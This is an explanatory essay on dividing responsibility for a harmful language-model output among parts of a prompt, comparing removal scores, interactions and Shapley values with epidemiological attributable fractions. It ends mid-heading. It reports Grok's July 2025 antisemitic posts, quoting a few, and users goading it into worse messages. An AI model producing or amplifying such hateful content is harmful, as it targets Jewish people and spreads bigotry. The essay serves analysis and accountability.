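# Dividing responsibility for a harmful model output among the parts of a prompt

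## Prompt components, harm scores and what it means for them to interact

Input attribution is the attempt to trace a machine-learning model's output back to parts of its input. For a large language model, the input is a prompt, which may contain standing instructions from the company that runs the service, earlier turns of a conversation, documents from a search and the user's latest question. An attribution method assigns each of these parts a number. When the output is harmful, people tend to read the numbers as shares of responsibility. That reading becomes difficult when the parts interact, because the harm may require several of them at once, or any one of several may be enough to cause it.

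One public example involves Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI (since renamed) runs on the social network X, where users bring it into a thread by tagging it. On 8 July 2025, Grok was posting antisemitic messages. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports some of them. Grok called itself "MechaHitler", remarked of the surname Steinberg "Every damn time, as they say", and proposed Adolf Hitler when a user asked which historical figure could best deal with Jewish people. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into posting worse messages.

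At the end of that week, xAI (2025) reported that an update had appended eleven outdated instructions to Grok's input. The update went live at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July and stayed live for 16 hours. Staff ran "multiple ablations and experiments" (an ablation removes something to see what changes) and named three of the eleven instructions as responsible. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was to understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its answer, and the third was to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging.

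In the same explanation, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2025), the company adds that these lines made Grok reinforce whatever leanings users had already brought in, "including any hate speech in the same X thread". On this account, the lines caused harm through their effect on how Grok responded to the thread. Musk placed more emphasis on the users' role, calling the bot "too compliant to user prompts", as quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The historian Angus Johnston disagreed. In TechCrunch's *xAI and Grok apologize for 'horrific behavior'* (2025), he objects that Grok itself began one of the most widely shared examples, with no earlier bigoted post in the thread and several users pushing back.

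This is hard to settle from what xAI released. The company gave no figures on how many replies staff sampled or how often a reply was hateful with a given line in place. It also gave no results for combinations, such as two of the lines together, or one line with and without a hostile thread. The repair did not depend on such results, because staff deleted all eleven lines and then replayed the posts and threads that had triggered Grok's hateful replies.

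### How a prompt gets its scores

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) defines a context attribution method as one that gives each part of the context a score "indicating the degree to which it is responsible" for a generated statement. Here, a part is responsible to the extent that it caused the model to write the statement, whether or not it supports the statement. For example, a sentence that the model misread can cause a false claim without supporting it.

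From here on, a *prompt component* is any part of the input that the analyst chooses to treat as one unit, such as a line of the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), an earlier turn, a retrieved document, a paragraph, a sentence, a word or a token. Researchers who study the insides of models also use "component" to mean a part of the model itself, such as a neuron or a layer.

Attributing a harm also requires a *harm score*, a number for how harmful the output is. A simple one is the share of many sampled answers to the same prompt that a judge, either a person or a program, marks as harmful. In *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic toxicity classifier over Grok's replies in a collection of about 1.1 million posts from March to October 2025. It flagged 366 of the replies (0.09%). Three annotators read all 366 and found that toxicity was rarely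 unprompted. Typically, a user had asked Grok to play a foul-mouthed character, or Grok had copied the tone of a hostile user.

That is some evidence for the role of the thread, but the classifier flagged no identity attacks, even though the period includes the MechaHitler episode. Migliarini and colleagues warn that moderators may have removed the worst replies before the data collection, and the company did delete some of Grok's posts that week. A harm score like this covers only the answers that reach the judge and only the harms that the judge can detect.

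The *harm function* v(S) is the harm score obtained when only the components in the set S are present. If N is the set of all the components under study, v(N) is the score of the full prompt and v(∅) is the score with all of them removed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a similar quantity, the probability that the model would still produce its original response after some parts of the context are removed. Their quantity concerns one particular response, whereas v(S) measures the rate of harmful answers, whatever their wording.

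The *removal score* of a component is how much the harm score falls when that component is removed and the rest are kept, v(N) − v(N without it). In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) use much the same operation to test whether models can predict their own behaviour. In one task, they ask a model which prompt component, once removed, most affects its output, and score the reply against the model's measured behaviour. In another, they sample answers before and after an edit to the prompt and check whether the most common answer changes.

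However, counting changes doesn't distinguish those that increase harm from those that reduce it. Huang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* that when users push back, a single flip rate combines cases where the model corrects a mistake with cases where it abandons a right answer. A removal score on the harm scale keeps its sign, so a safety instruction gets a negative score if deleting it makes the answers more harmful.

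Researchers compute attribution scores in three main ways. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes them for model inputs in general. A removal-based score is the difference in the output when researchers delete the component and run the model again. A gradient-based score measures, without editing the text, how steeply the output would change under a tiny change in the numbers that encode the component. For surrogate-model scores, researchers delete many random subsets of components, fit a simple formula that predicts the output from which components were present, and use the formula's coefficients as the scores.

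These methods need different amounts of computation. Removal takes at least one extra run per component. A gradient takes only one or a few passes through the model, but it describes the effect of small changes rather than deletions. Surrogates can need fewer runs than there are components. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored a context of 98 sentences with 32 ablations, which works because only a handful of sentences usually matter to a given statement.

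Explanations from any method that deletes text may misrepresent the model, because the altered prompts can be unnatural and unlike its usual inputs (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025, *Interpretation Meets Safety*). *Compared to What?* (2026) warns that models may react to any edit, so an analyst should first check how much the output changes under an edit that ought not to matter.

### A line, a thread and four numbers

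In an invented example loosely modelled on Grok, an operator's system prompt contains the line "match the tone of the thread", and a user calls the bot into a hostile thread. The analyst treats the line and the thread as two components, keeps the user's question in every prompt, and samples answers to the four prompts formed by including or omitting each component.

| Components present | Harmful answers per 100 |
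|---|---|
| neither | 1 |
| the line only | 4 |
| the hostile thread only | 3 |
| the line and the hostile thread | 12 |

By itself the line adds 3 harmful answers per 100 (4 − 1), and by itself the thread adds 2 (3 − 1). If neither affected what the other does, the full prompt would produce 1 + 3 + 2 = 6. It produces 12. The surplus is the *interaction*:

v(both) − v(line) − v(thread) + v(neither) = 12 − 4 − 3 + 1 = 6

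Two components interact when the effect of one depends on whether the other is present, and the same 6 turns up whichever way one looks at it. The line adds 3 answers without the thread and 9 with it. The thread adds 2 without the line and 8 with it. The gap is 6 both times, so there is no sense in which the surplus belongs more to the line than to the thread. (It is a surplus over *adding*. Someone who measures effects as ratios would notice that the line multiplies the harm by 4, the thread by 3 and the two together by 12, and would report no interaction.)

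Deleting the line takes the harm from 12 to 3, a removal score of 9, and deleting the thread takes it from 12 to 4, a score of 8. These scores sum to 17, although the two components together raise the harm by only 11, because each score includes the whole interaction and the sum counts it twice. On its own, the line adds 3 and the thread adds 2, which sum to 5 and leave the interaction out. Anyone who wants two scores that sum to 11 has to allocate the interaction of 6 between the components. One rule for doing so is the Shapley value, which averages a component's effect over the possible orders of adding it.

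Two thirds of the removal score of 9 comes from the interaction, but the analyst can't tell this from the score, because a line that had its whole effect alone could also score 9. Zhang and colleagues' statement that direct perturbation "fails to capture synergistic interactions" is therefore true in the sense that the score doesn't identify the interaction, but a little misleading because the score does include it.

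Surrogate models have the same problem. *AttriBoT* (2024) presents the linear fit behind ContextCite as a way to approximate leave-one-out scores, another name for removal scores. But an ordinary linear fit to the four rows of the table, weighted equally, gives coefficients of 6 for the line and 5 for the thread, where removal gave 9 and 8. The fit also misses every row by 1.5. With no interaction, the two methods would agree and the fit would be exact.

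This works well for some prompts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a response about the weather in Antarctica that depends mainly on two sentences of the context. On the logarithmic scale they use for probabilities, removing both sentences has nearly the same effect as adding together the effects of removing each one alone, and the linear formula closely matches the model's behavior. Each sentence's score then has a clear meaning, regardless of the order in which sentences are removed or which others are present.

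Finding out which situation applies requires running the combinations. To measure interactions, Huang and Zhang replay a scripted exchange with and without one user line, while also varying the wording of the pushback, the text to which the model has already committed itself and the format of the answer. This took about 760,000 replays across eleven models. For Grok's eleven appended lines plus a thread, removing one part at a time takes 13 versions of the prompt, including the full one, while testing all combinations takes 4,096. There are only 66 pairs, and outsiders would already have learned a lot from testing those.

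### Joint need and redundancy

Interaction has two pure forms, which make removal scores misleading in opposite directions. We can illustrate both by keeping the line, the thread and the 12 harmful answers under the full prompt, and changing the other rows.

Suppose first that the harm is 0 unless both the line and the thread are present. This is *joint need*, where the harm occurs only if all of the components are present. Deleting either one removes the entire harm, so each gets a removal score of 12. If we read the scores as shares, each component is 100% responsible, and the shares sum to 200%. Attributable fractions in epidemiology can also sum to more than 100%.

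Suppose instead that the harm is 0 with neither component but 12 with the line only, the thread only or both. This is *redundancy*, where any one of the components is enough to produce the harm. Deleting either component leaves the other in place, so the harm stays at 12 and both removal scores are 0. An analyst who tested only single removals would conclude that the harm came from somewhere else in the prompt, or from the model. The interaction is 12 under joint need and −12 under redundancy, although the output that prompted the investigation is the same in both.

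Redundancy is easy to produce by accident. Two retrieved pages may repeat the same false claim, or two people may write nearly the same instruction into different parts of a system. Something like the second case may have happened with Grok. Before the company's explanation appeared, NPR had traced the behaviour to a different line in the published system prompt, which told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. That line is not among the eleven, but it closely resembles the appended line about offending the politically correct, and the reported dates suggest that both were in force for some hours on 7 and 8 July. If either line was enough to cause the behaviour, removing only one would have revealed little about its effect.

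The company removed the published line on 8 July. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that the revised prompt again encouraged politically incorrect claims, now with a demand for empirical evidence. The line's return after the repair does not show that it was harmless all along, because a line that causes harm only in combination with the appended instructions will seem harmless once they are gone.

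Johnston's objection is in effect that the number in the "line only" row is not zero, meaning that the instructions could lead Grok to produce harmful output without any hateful post to imitate. A single thread is enough to show this, provided nothing else in the thread had the same effect as a hateful post. It cannot show how large the number is, so it leaves open whether hostile threads multiplied the problem.

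### What one score has to answer for

Part of the difficulty is that the word "responsible" covers at least three questions: what produced the output, what would prevent it, and who should answer for it.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues define their scores by the first question and check them by the second. They reason that removing a part that really led to the response should substantially affect the response. This causes no problem in the Antarctica example. Under redundancy, however, the two questions have different answers. The line and the thread were both present and each was enough to produce the harm, so preventing it would have required removing both. Under joint need, removing either one is enough, so the analyst can choose whichever is easier to remove. For an operator, that will nearly always be its own instruction rather than what strangers write on a social network.

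xAI addressed the first question when it named three operative lines, and the second when it deleted eleven. Neither step answers the third, which concerned lawmakers in the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from Senator Hickenlooper's office. After Grok engaged in Holocaust denial in May 2025, xAI had blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and promised new checks. The lawmakers asked what those checks were, and whether tests before the May and July updates had shown any problems.

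Those are questions about who wrote an instruction, who reviewed it, and what they knew about hostile threads before they released it. Such facts are not inputs to the harm function. In the invented example, the removal scores would be 9 and 8 whether the operator had a written warning that the line would go wrong in hostile threads or had no way of foreseeing it.

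## The view that causes acting together have no separate shares

Setting aside blame and foresight, we may still want to know how much of the harm came from the line and how much from the thread. Epidemiologists faced the same question decades ago with smoking, alcohol and asbestos, and many of them decided that it has no answer when the causes act together. Even if we know exactly what each cause does, we can't give each a separate share, because some of the cases result from both causes acting together.

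### Fractions that overlap

The usual measure is the *attributable fraction* (AF), the proportion of cases that would not have occurred had a given cause been absent. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, gives the formula as

AF = [P(D) − P(D | unexposed)] / P(D)

Here P(D) is the probability of the disease in the whole population over some period, and P(D | unexposed) is the probability among unexposed people. If everyone in the group is exposed, the formula becomes (RR − 1)/RR, where RR, the relative risk, is the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it. For a single prompt, the attributable fraction of a component is its removal score divided by v(N).

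In *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, Rothman and Greenland (2005) work through an invented table of head and neck cancer rates. They give the rates as cases per 100,000 person-years (one person-year is one person followed for one year) and assume that the differences between the rates are entirely causal.

| | Non-drinkers | Drinkers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 1 | 3 |
| Smokers | 4 | 12 |

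People who both smoke and drink have a rate of 12. If they had not smoked, the rate would have been 3, so 9 of every 12 cases, or 75%, are attributable to smoking. If they had smoked but not drunk, it would have been 4, so 8 of every 12, or 67%, are attributable to alcohol. The two shares add up to 142%. But 1 case in 12 would have occurred without either exposure, so removing both prevents only 11 of the 12, or 92%. The sum is too high by 50 points, or 6 cases, because it counts the 6 cases that needed both smoking and alcohol twice.

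The invented chatbot example uses the same four numbers, with the operator's line in place of smoking and the hostile thread in place of alcohol. So 75% of the harmful answers under the full prompt are attributable to the line and 67% to the thread. The operator could correctly say that hostile threads accounted for two thirds of the problem, but not that its own line accounted for only the remaining third.

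Measuring effects as ratios makes the interaction disappear. A quarter of the harm remains without the line, a third without the thread, and a twelfth without either, which is the product of the first two fractions. But the reductions from removing each part alone, three quarters and two thirds, still add up to 142%.

Our World in Data, a website that publishes global statistics, explains the same point with a hypothetical disease. Removing either hepatitis C or smoking would cut deaths by 60%, and removing both would cut them by 80%, not 120%. The simplest explanation is that 40% of the deaths needed both causes.

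### Sufficient causes

Rothman and Greenland explain the overlap with a model of what a complete cause is. A *sufficient cause* is a minimal set of conditions and events that inevitably produces the disease, where "minimal" means that none of them is superfluous. Each member of the set is a *component cause*. Epidemiologists draw the set as a pie and its members as slices, and the disease begins when some pie is complete. (The drawing is a little treacherous, since slices look like shares. Their sizes mean nothing.)

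Their everyday example is a light switch. The light needs power, sound wiring and a working bulb as well as the switch, but people think of the switch as the cause because it is usually the last thing to change. The components needn't act at the same time. Someone can be left with poor balance by a head injury, then fall on an icy path years later and break a hip. The injury, the ice, the person's shoes and the lack of a handrail interacted to cause the fracture.

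On the simplest reading of the cancer table, the 12 cases among smoking drinkers come from four kinds of pie:

| The sufficient cause includes | Cases | Attributable to smoking | Attributable to alcohol |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither smoking nor alcohol | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| smoking but not alcohol | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| alcohol but not smoking | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| smoking and alcohol | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 12 | 9 | 8 |

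Under the model, we cannot say that smoking did more than alcohol in the 6 cases in the fourth row, because the pie is incomplete if either is missing.

Rothman and Greenland's best illustration, taken from the epidemiologist Brian MacMahon, is yellow shanks, a trait of certain fowl. A bird gets yellow shanks only if it has the right genes and eats yellow corn. A farmer who keeps several strains and feeds them all yellow corn sees the trait in only one strain and concludes that it is genetic. A neighbour who keeps only the susceptible strain, and feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, concludes that the trait comes from the diet. Both observed correctly, but Rothman and Greenland conclude that "there is no reasonable way to allocate a portion of the causation" to genes or environment.

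People who study chatbots can be in the position of either farmer. Someone who reads a month of public conversations that share a system prompt will find that user hostility explains which replies turned nasty. An engineer who replays one hostile thread under an old and a new system prompt will find that the change in instructions explains the difference in replies. When Migliarini and colleagues found that Grok was rarely toxic unprompted, they were comparing replies to different users. If all those users had the same system prompt at the time, the prompt could not have accounted for differences between the replies, however much it contributed to the toxicity.

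Rothman and Greenland conclude that the sum of the fractions attributable to each component cause "has no upper limit", because each case can be attributed to every component of its causal pie. If every case of a disease needs the same five components, the fractions add up to 500%. If Grok's posts had required all three of the lines that xAI named and a hostile thread, the fractions would have added up to 400%.

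This view undermines the common argument that one cause can account only for what the others leave over. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health wrote an unpublished but much-discussed paper proposing that workplace exposures accounted for as much as 40% of cancer. Critics replied by adding up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and finding that much less than 40% was left. Rothman and Greenland call this reply fallacious because it assumes that each case has only one cause. The 40% may well have been too high, but subtraction can't show that. Similarly, adding up what the users did can't show that a system prompt was harmless.

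The model also explains why an attributable fraction is not a fixed property of a cause. How strong a component looks depends on how common its partners are. Suppose the line is in every prompt and one thread in ten is hostile. The average is then 4.8 harmful answers per 100, against 4 if no thread were hostile, so 17% of the harm is attributable to hostile threads. If half the threads are hostile, the average is 8 and the fraction is 50%. The line's own effect grows from 3.6 extra harmful answers per 100 to 6. The language model and the line are the same in both cases, and only the proportion of hostile threads differs.

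### Eighty years of sums that come to 100%

Krieger (2017), in *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health*, collects cases in which researchers made the causes of ill health add up to 100%, although clear refutations go back to the 1930s. In one case, Richard Doll and Richard Peto published estimates in 1981, commissioned by the US government, of what causes American cancer deaths. Their table attributed 30% of deaths to tobacco and 35% to diet, and all its figures together came to 97%. They warned that the causes overlap and hoped that nobody would add the figures together, but people did. Peto published nearly the same table in 1985, with a new row giving the total as "200 or more" and a note that the listed figures came to about 100 only by coincidence.

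In a more recent case, Cristian Tomasetti and Bert Vogelstein confused a share of the variation with a share of the causation. They reported in *Science* in 2015 that the lifetime risk of cancer in different tissues correlates at 0.81 with the number of times the tissue's stem cells divide. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in risk that it accounts for, about 65%. They attributed that share to "bad luck" in cell division, which left only a third for environment and inheritance. Clarice Weinberg and Dmitri Zaykin replied with a thought experiment, which Krieger quotes, in which the whole population is exposed to a carcinogen that doubles the rate of every cancer in the study. Half of all cases would then be due to the carcinogen, but bad luck would still "explain" two thirds, because the correlation is computed on a logarithmic scale and would not change.

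Krieger thinks the error persists because people still treat nature and nurture as rivals, a habit she traces to Francis Galton in 1874. She quotes the philosopher Evelyn Fox Keller, who borrows a comparison from the primatologist Hans Kummer to argue that asking how much of a trait comes from genes is like asking whether the drummer or the drum makes the drumming. Keller allows that, given many performances, one can sensibly ask how much of the *variation* in sound comes from differences between drummers and how much from differences between drums.

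The statistician R. A. Fisher defended the opposing view, that causes acting together can have separate shares. In 1933 the biologist Lancelot Hogben asked him what it could mean to say that heredity accounts for 90% of some variance if heredity and environment depend on each other. Fisher replied that such interactions were exceptional, and that many would become additive, or nearly so, on a better-chosen scale.

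Fisher's remedy works exactly for the four numbers in the cancer table. On a logarithmic scale, the line contributes log 4 and the thread log 3, which add up to log 12. The line therefore gets 56% of the rise in the logarithm and the thread 44%, with no double counting. But these are not shares of the harmful answers. Deleting the line would prevent 75% of those answers, and nobody could pick out a particular 56% that the line caused. The remedy also fails for pure joint need, where neither component adds anything by itself on any scale and the two together produce the whole rise.

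Krieger overstates her case when she writes that the fractions for several causes must add up to more than 100%. If the line and the thread added their effects, the full prompt would give 6 harmful answers, and the fractions would be 50% and 33%, which total 83%. For two causes that never prevent harm, the total exceeds 100% only when the cases that needed both causes outnumber the cases that would have occurred anyway plus those for which either cause alone was enough. In the cancer table, these counts are 6 and 1. A total below 100% is therefore not evidence that the causes act separately.

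Large official projects still assign causes in this way. *On the Unfairness of the 'Fair-share Principle' for Health Research* criticises the Global Burden of Disease study for giving each unit of lost health a single "proximal" cause, which creates the illusion that the causes are independent. If they were, removing one would reduce the loss by exactly the amount attributed to it, but this rarely happens.

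### Whether dividing is meaningless

Under Rothman and Greenland's position, each fraction is still correct. Smoking accounts for 75% of the cases, but alcohol may account for more than the remaining 25%. Levine goes further and holds that attempts to partition causality among forces that act together are meaningless. She cites the statistician Oscar Kempthorne, who attacked such attempts in a 1978 paper on nature and nurture.

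Levine distinguishes two readings of an attributable fraction, one of which treats it as a partition showing how much of a disease a factor explains. On that reading, some people conclude that 75% of breast cancer is not understood because the main known risk factors have an attributable fraction of about 25%. Levine objects that when a heart attack required both high blood pressure and high cholesterol, assigning it to one of them is often arbitrary. She adds that a broad enough definition of the exposure can produce almost any fraction. If being over 15 years old counts as a risk factor for breast cancer, the fraction reaches 100% but reveals nothing about the cause. An analyst who treats a whole conversation as one prompt component can likewise get a very high score and learn nothing about what caused the output.

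Some people read the fraction as a forecast of how much disease would disappear if the exposure were removed. Levine accepts this reading only if someone can name an intervention that would lower the risk and change nothing else. Such an intervention is hard to name for obesity. Persuading people to eat differently and performing liposuction would both reduce obesity, but there is no reason to expect them to have the same effect on deaths.

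Prompts meet Levine's condition better than most diseases do. Deleting a line from a system prompt is a specific act, and the operator can make the same deletion in production that the analyst made in the test. The thread meets the condition less clearly, because the operator can't delete it. The operator could stop the bot from answering in hostile threads, but that is a different intervention, and the thread's removal score of 8 does not predict its effect.

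Much of Kempthorne's anger was about data in which no intervention occurs. He was writing about heredity and IQ, where nobody assigns genes or upbringings to children, and he thought it "plainly ludicrous" to suppose that such data could establish what an intervention would do. That objection doesn't apply to someone who has run the prompt with and without the line. The objection to partitioning still applies, however the numbers were obtained, because it is an objection to presenting a division as something one has found. Someone who openly adopts a rule for dividing the 6 shared cases, and gives a reason for the rule, isn't claiming to have found the division, so "meaningless" seems too strong a word for what they are doing.

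### Cases that removal does not count

Attributable fractions can also be too small to be shares, not just too large. In *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, Greenland and Robins (1988) distinguish *excess cases* from *etiologic cases*. An excess case would not have occurred within the study period without the exposure. An etiologic case is one in which the exposure played any part. Every excess case is etiologic, but some etiologic cases are not excess cases, because an exposure may bring forward a disease that would have occurred anyway. The attributable fraction, as textbooks traditionally define it, counts only excess cases.

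Greenland and Robins imagine a group of former soldiers who were exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Within 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, compared with an expected 18 without the exposure. The excess is 6 cases, or 25% of the total. Perhaps the radiation caused mutations in 6 men and did nothing to the others, in which case it played a part in only those 6 cases. But perhaps it aged everybody's bone marrow by five years. Then it played a part in all 24 cases, because every man fell ill earlier than he would have, and the 6 who fell ill in the last five years would otherwise have stayed healthy to the end of the study. Both explanations produce the same data, so researchers could not distinguish them by running a larger study.

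Greenland and Robins discuss proposed legislation that would compensate a victim in full if and only if the probability that the exposure caused the disease was above 50%. In the ageing story that probability is 100%, but the excess fraction is 25%, so a court that used the excess fraction would deny compensation to all 24 men. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* describes a closely related mistake as a common fallacy, that of treating the excess *rate* as the probability of causation.

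In their starkest example, a machine-gun bullet kills a soldier on the Somme, and ten seconds later an artillery shell explodes in his trench. Suppose the shell would have killed him if the bullet hadn't. He would still have been dead by evening without either one of them, so both removal effects are zero, even though the bullet killed him.

The soldier's death is a case of redundancy, which can also reduce the removal scores of prompt components to 0. If a component only increases harm, its removal score divided by v(N) is the minimum proportion of the harmful answers in which it can have played a part, and the true proportion may be far higher. An analyst who sees a score near zero can conclude only that deleting this component alone would have prevented little harm.

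In the soldier's case, we know the bullet was the cause because it arrived first. Timing can't identify the cause in a prompt, because a language model processes the whole prompt before it writes the first word of its answer. If only the line or only the thread caused the harm, the evidence would have to come from inside the model, since the harm function can't provide it.

### What rerunning the model settles

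An epidemiologist can't observe the same person both smoking and not smoking over the same forty years, so has to compare different people, who may differ in many other ways. Rothman and Greenland therefore had to ask their readers to assume that the differences between rates were effects. With prompts, the analyst decides which components are present and can run every combination, so the differences between the rates are effects, apart from sampling error and any side effects of cutting text.

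Even accurate rates don't always show how causes combine. Epidemiologists illustrate this with a population of two people and two exposures, A and B. In one version, either exposure is enough to make the first person ill, while the second falls ill only if exposed to both. In another, the first person falls ill if exposed to A and the second if exposed to B. Both versions give the same rates: 0% with neither exposure, 50% with A only, 50% with B only and 100% with both. The interaction is zero in both versions, but for different reasons. The exposures act independently in the second version, whereas in the first, one person's need for both exposures cancels out the other's susceptibility to either.

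The same can happen in the cancer table. In the simplest reading, 6 cases needed both exposures and there were none for which either was enough. But the four rates would be identical if 8 cases needed both, 2 needed either one, only 1 was due to smoking alone, and none was due to alcohol alone. The removal effects would still be 9 and 8. Their sum would then count 8 cases twice and omit 2, so the difference would again be 6.

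An analyst of prompts is in a much better position here than an epidemiologist. If the rates are averages over many threads, the analyst can rerun each thread under every version of the prompt and see which parts of the prompt each thread needed to produce the harmful output. That would be enough to tell the versions apart in the example with two people. If the model always picks the most likely next word, so that each prompt has one fixed answer, rerunning reveals the structure completely.

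With random sampling, some doubt remains about individual answers. Repeated sampling might show that a thread yields 12 harmful answers per 100 with the line and 3 without it, but not whether a particular harmful answer would have been harmless without the line. Fixing the random seed (the number that starts the sampling) pairs each answer given with the line to one given without it, but another, equally correct sampling routine could pair them differently and produce the same rates.

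None of this fixes the double counting, since 75% and 67% add up to 142% however precisely they are measured. Removing the components in sequence does give shares that add up. If the line is deleted first, it accounts for 9 of the harmful answers and the thread for 2; if the thread is deleted first, it accounts for 8 and the line for 3. Both pairs add up to 11, but the shares depend on the order of removal. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* (Erren and Morfeld, 2011) makes this point about exposures in general and recommends average attributable fractions as the solution.

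Greenland and Robins treat the division of responsibility as a decision. They consider people with lung cancer who would not have developed it without both asbestos and smoking. The fractions for the two exposures add up to more than one, so if each responsible party paid its fraction of the loss, the victim could collect more than the whole loss. One remedy is to choose a proportion p of the shared cases to charge to one party and charge the rest to the other. They call choosing p "a legal rather than a scientific problem". The parties need not pay equally just because both exposures were necessary. In the 1980s, according to Greenland and Robins, courts usually made the party responsible for the asbestos pay in full even when the victim smoked, which amounts to setting p at 1 for asbestos.

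On the simplest reading of the chatbot example, the line's share is 3 + 6p of the 12 harmful answers and the thread's is 2 + 6(1 − p). As p rises from 0 to 1, the line's share rises from 25% to 75% of the harm and the thread's falls from 67% to 17%. The two shares total 11 answers whatever p is, and the four measured rates give no reason to prefer one value of p over another.

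## The view that a fair rule can divide the joint effect

Some people think the shared cases can be divided fairly. They accept that the four rates don't determine p, but argue that a few modest requirements do. If the two scores must sum to the total effect, and must treat the line and the thread alike wherever the two behave alike, then p must be one half. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proved a general version of this in 1953, and his rule is now called the Shapley value. It applies to cooperative games. A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a number v(S) for what each group S can achieve together.

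Shapley wanted a number for what a game is worth to each player, not a way to apportion blame. *A value for n-person games* (2009), a reprint of the 1953 paper, opens by pointing out that game theory assumes players can evaluate every prospect they face, which ought to include the prospect of having to play a game. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes that number as the player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". To apply it to a prompt, we treat the components as the players and the harm function as v.

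### Averaging over orders

The rule starts with none of the components and adds them one at a time, measuring how much the harm score rises at each step. A line and a thread can be added in two possible orders.

| Order of adding | The line adds | The thread adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| line, then thread | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| thread, then line | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| average | 6 | 5 | 11 |

The line's Shapley value is (3 + 9)/2 = 6 and the thread's is (2 + 8)/2 = 5. Whichever component is added second gets the whole interaction of 6, so averaging over the two orders gives each component half of it. The line gets its own 3 plus 3, and the thread gets its own 2 plus 3.

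For n components, the Shapley value of component i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of components in S. The second bracket is what i adds when the members of S are already there. The first is the proportion of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

The weights matter once there are three components. Suppose the thread contains two hostile posts, A and B, and the harm score is 12 if the line is present with at least one of them, and 0 otherwise. Of the six possible orders, the line completes the harmful combination in the four where at least one post precedes it, A completes it in one, and B in one. The line therefore gets 12 × 4/6 = 8, and each post gets 2. Removal scores would be 12 for the line and 0 for each post, because the harm score stays at 12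 when only one post is removed.

This is a large part of the rule's appeal. In the pure cases of joint need and redundancy, where the removal scores sum to 24 and to 0, the Shapley value gives the line and the thread 6 each, so it neither counts the harm twice nor loses it. (The same pair of scores now covers two opposite situations, which is one motive for scoring combinations as well as single components.)

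### The conditions that force the answer

A strong argument for averaging over orders is that it is the only rule that meets four conditions. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) states these conditions in their modern form.

*Efficiency* requires the scores to sum to v(N) − v(∅). In the example, the sum is 11 rather than 12 because one answer in 100 is harmful with neither component present, and neither component should get a share of that answer. In Shapley's setting, v(∅) was zero because a group with no players earns nothing, but a language model can respond harmfully even when every component under study is removed.

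*Symmetry* means that two components get the same score if each adds the same amount to any set of the other components. The analyst can't give a line a higher score just because the operator wrote it or because it comes first in the prompt.

Under the *null player* condition, a component gets zero if it never changes the harm score, whatever other components are present. A removal score of zero doesn't show that a component is null, since the component may be redundant.

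*Additivity* applies to harm scores that are sums. If one judge counts answers with slurs, another counts answers with threats, and the analyst adds the counts, then a component's score for the total must equal its score for slurs plus its score for threats. The modern version, linearity, also covers averages. Averaging the harm over a thousand threads and then scoring the components gives the same result as scoring the components in each thread and then averaging the scores.

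For two components, the proof is short. The harm function splits into four pieces: a constant 1, a 3 that appears whenever the line is present, a 2 that appears whenever the thread is present, and a 6 that appears only when both are. Neither component affects the constant, so neither gets anything for it. The thread is a null player in the second piece, so by efficiency the line gets all 3. In the same way, the thread gets all of the 2. The two are interchangeable in the last piece, so by symmetry they get 3 each. By additivity, the line's total is 6 and the thread's is 5. The general proof likewise splits any harm function into one piece for each set of components, and the members of each set share its piece equally.

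The argument relies heavily on additivity, the hardest of the four conditions to defend as fair. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, showed that the argument works without it. He kept efficiency and symmetry and replaced the other two conditions with *strong monotonicity*, under which a player who adds at least as much to every group in one game as in another must not score lower in the first game. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets these three conditions.

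Strong monotonicity excludes dividing the interaction in proportion to what each component adds alone. Under that rule, the line gets 3/5 of the interaction of 6, for a score of 6.6, and the thread scores 4.4. Now suppose a more hostile thread adds 6 by itself rather than 2, while the line still adds 3 without the thread and 9 with it. The interaction is still 6, but the line's share of it falls to 3/9 and its score falls to 5, even though its effect is unchanged with or without the thread. The line's Shapley value stays at 6.

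The conditions can be limited to games built from the one prompt being analysed, which addresses another possible objection, that they constrain a rule's behaviour across all possible games. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, proved that it is enough to impose them on a single game, its subgames, and the sums and differences of these. For a prompt, a subgame is the harm function with some components always excluded, so the argument needn't refer to unrelated prompts.

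The conditions are chosen, and people dispute whether they suit every question about a prompt. Price and MacNicoll (2015), in *Multiple Interacting Risk Factors*, compared the game-theoretic division of disease risk with the older practice of choosing weights for the interactions. They found that, for relative and attributable risks, the game-theoretic division is the one that weights the interactions equally. They therefore see the problem as choosing a meaningful set of weights.

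### The same average in epidemiology

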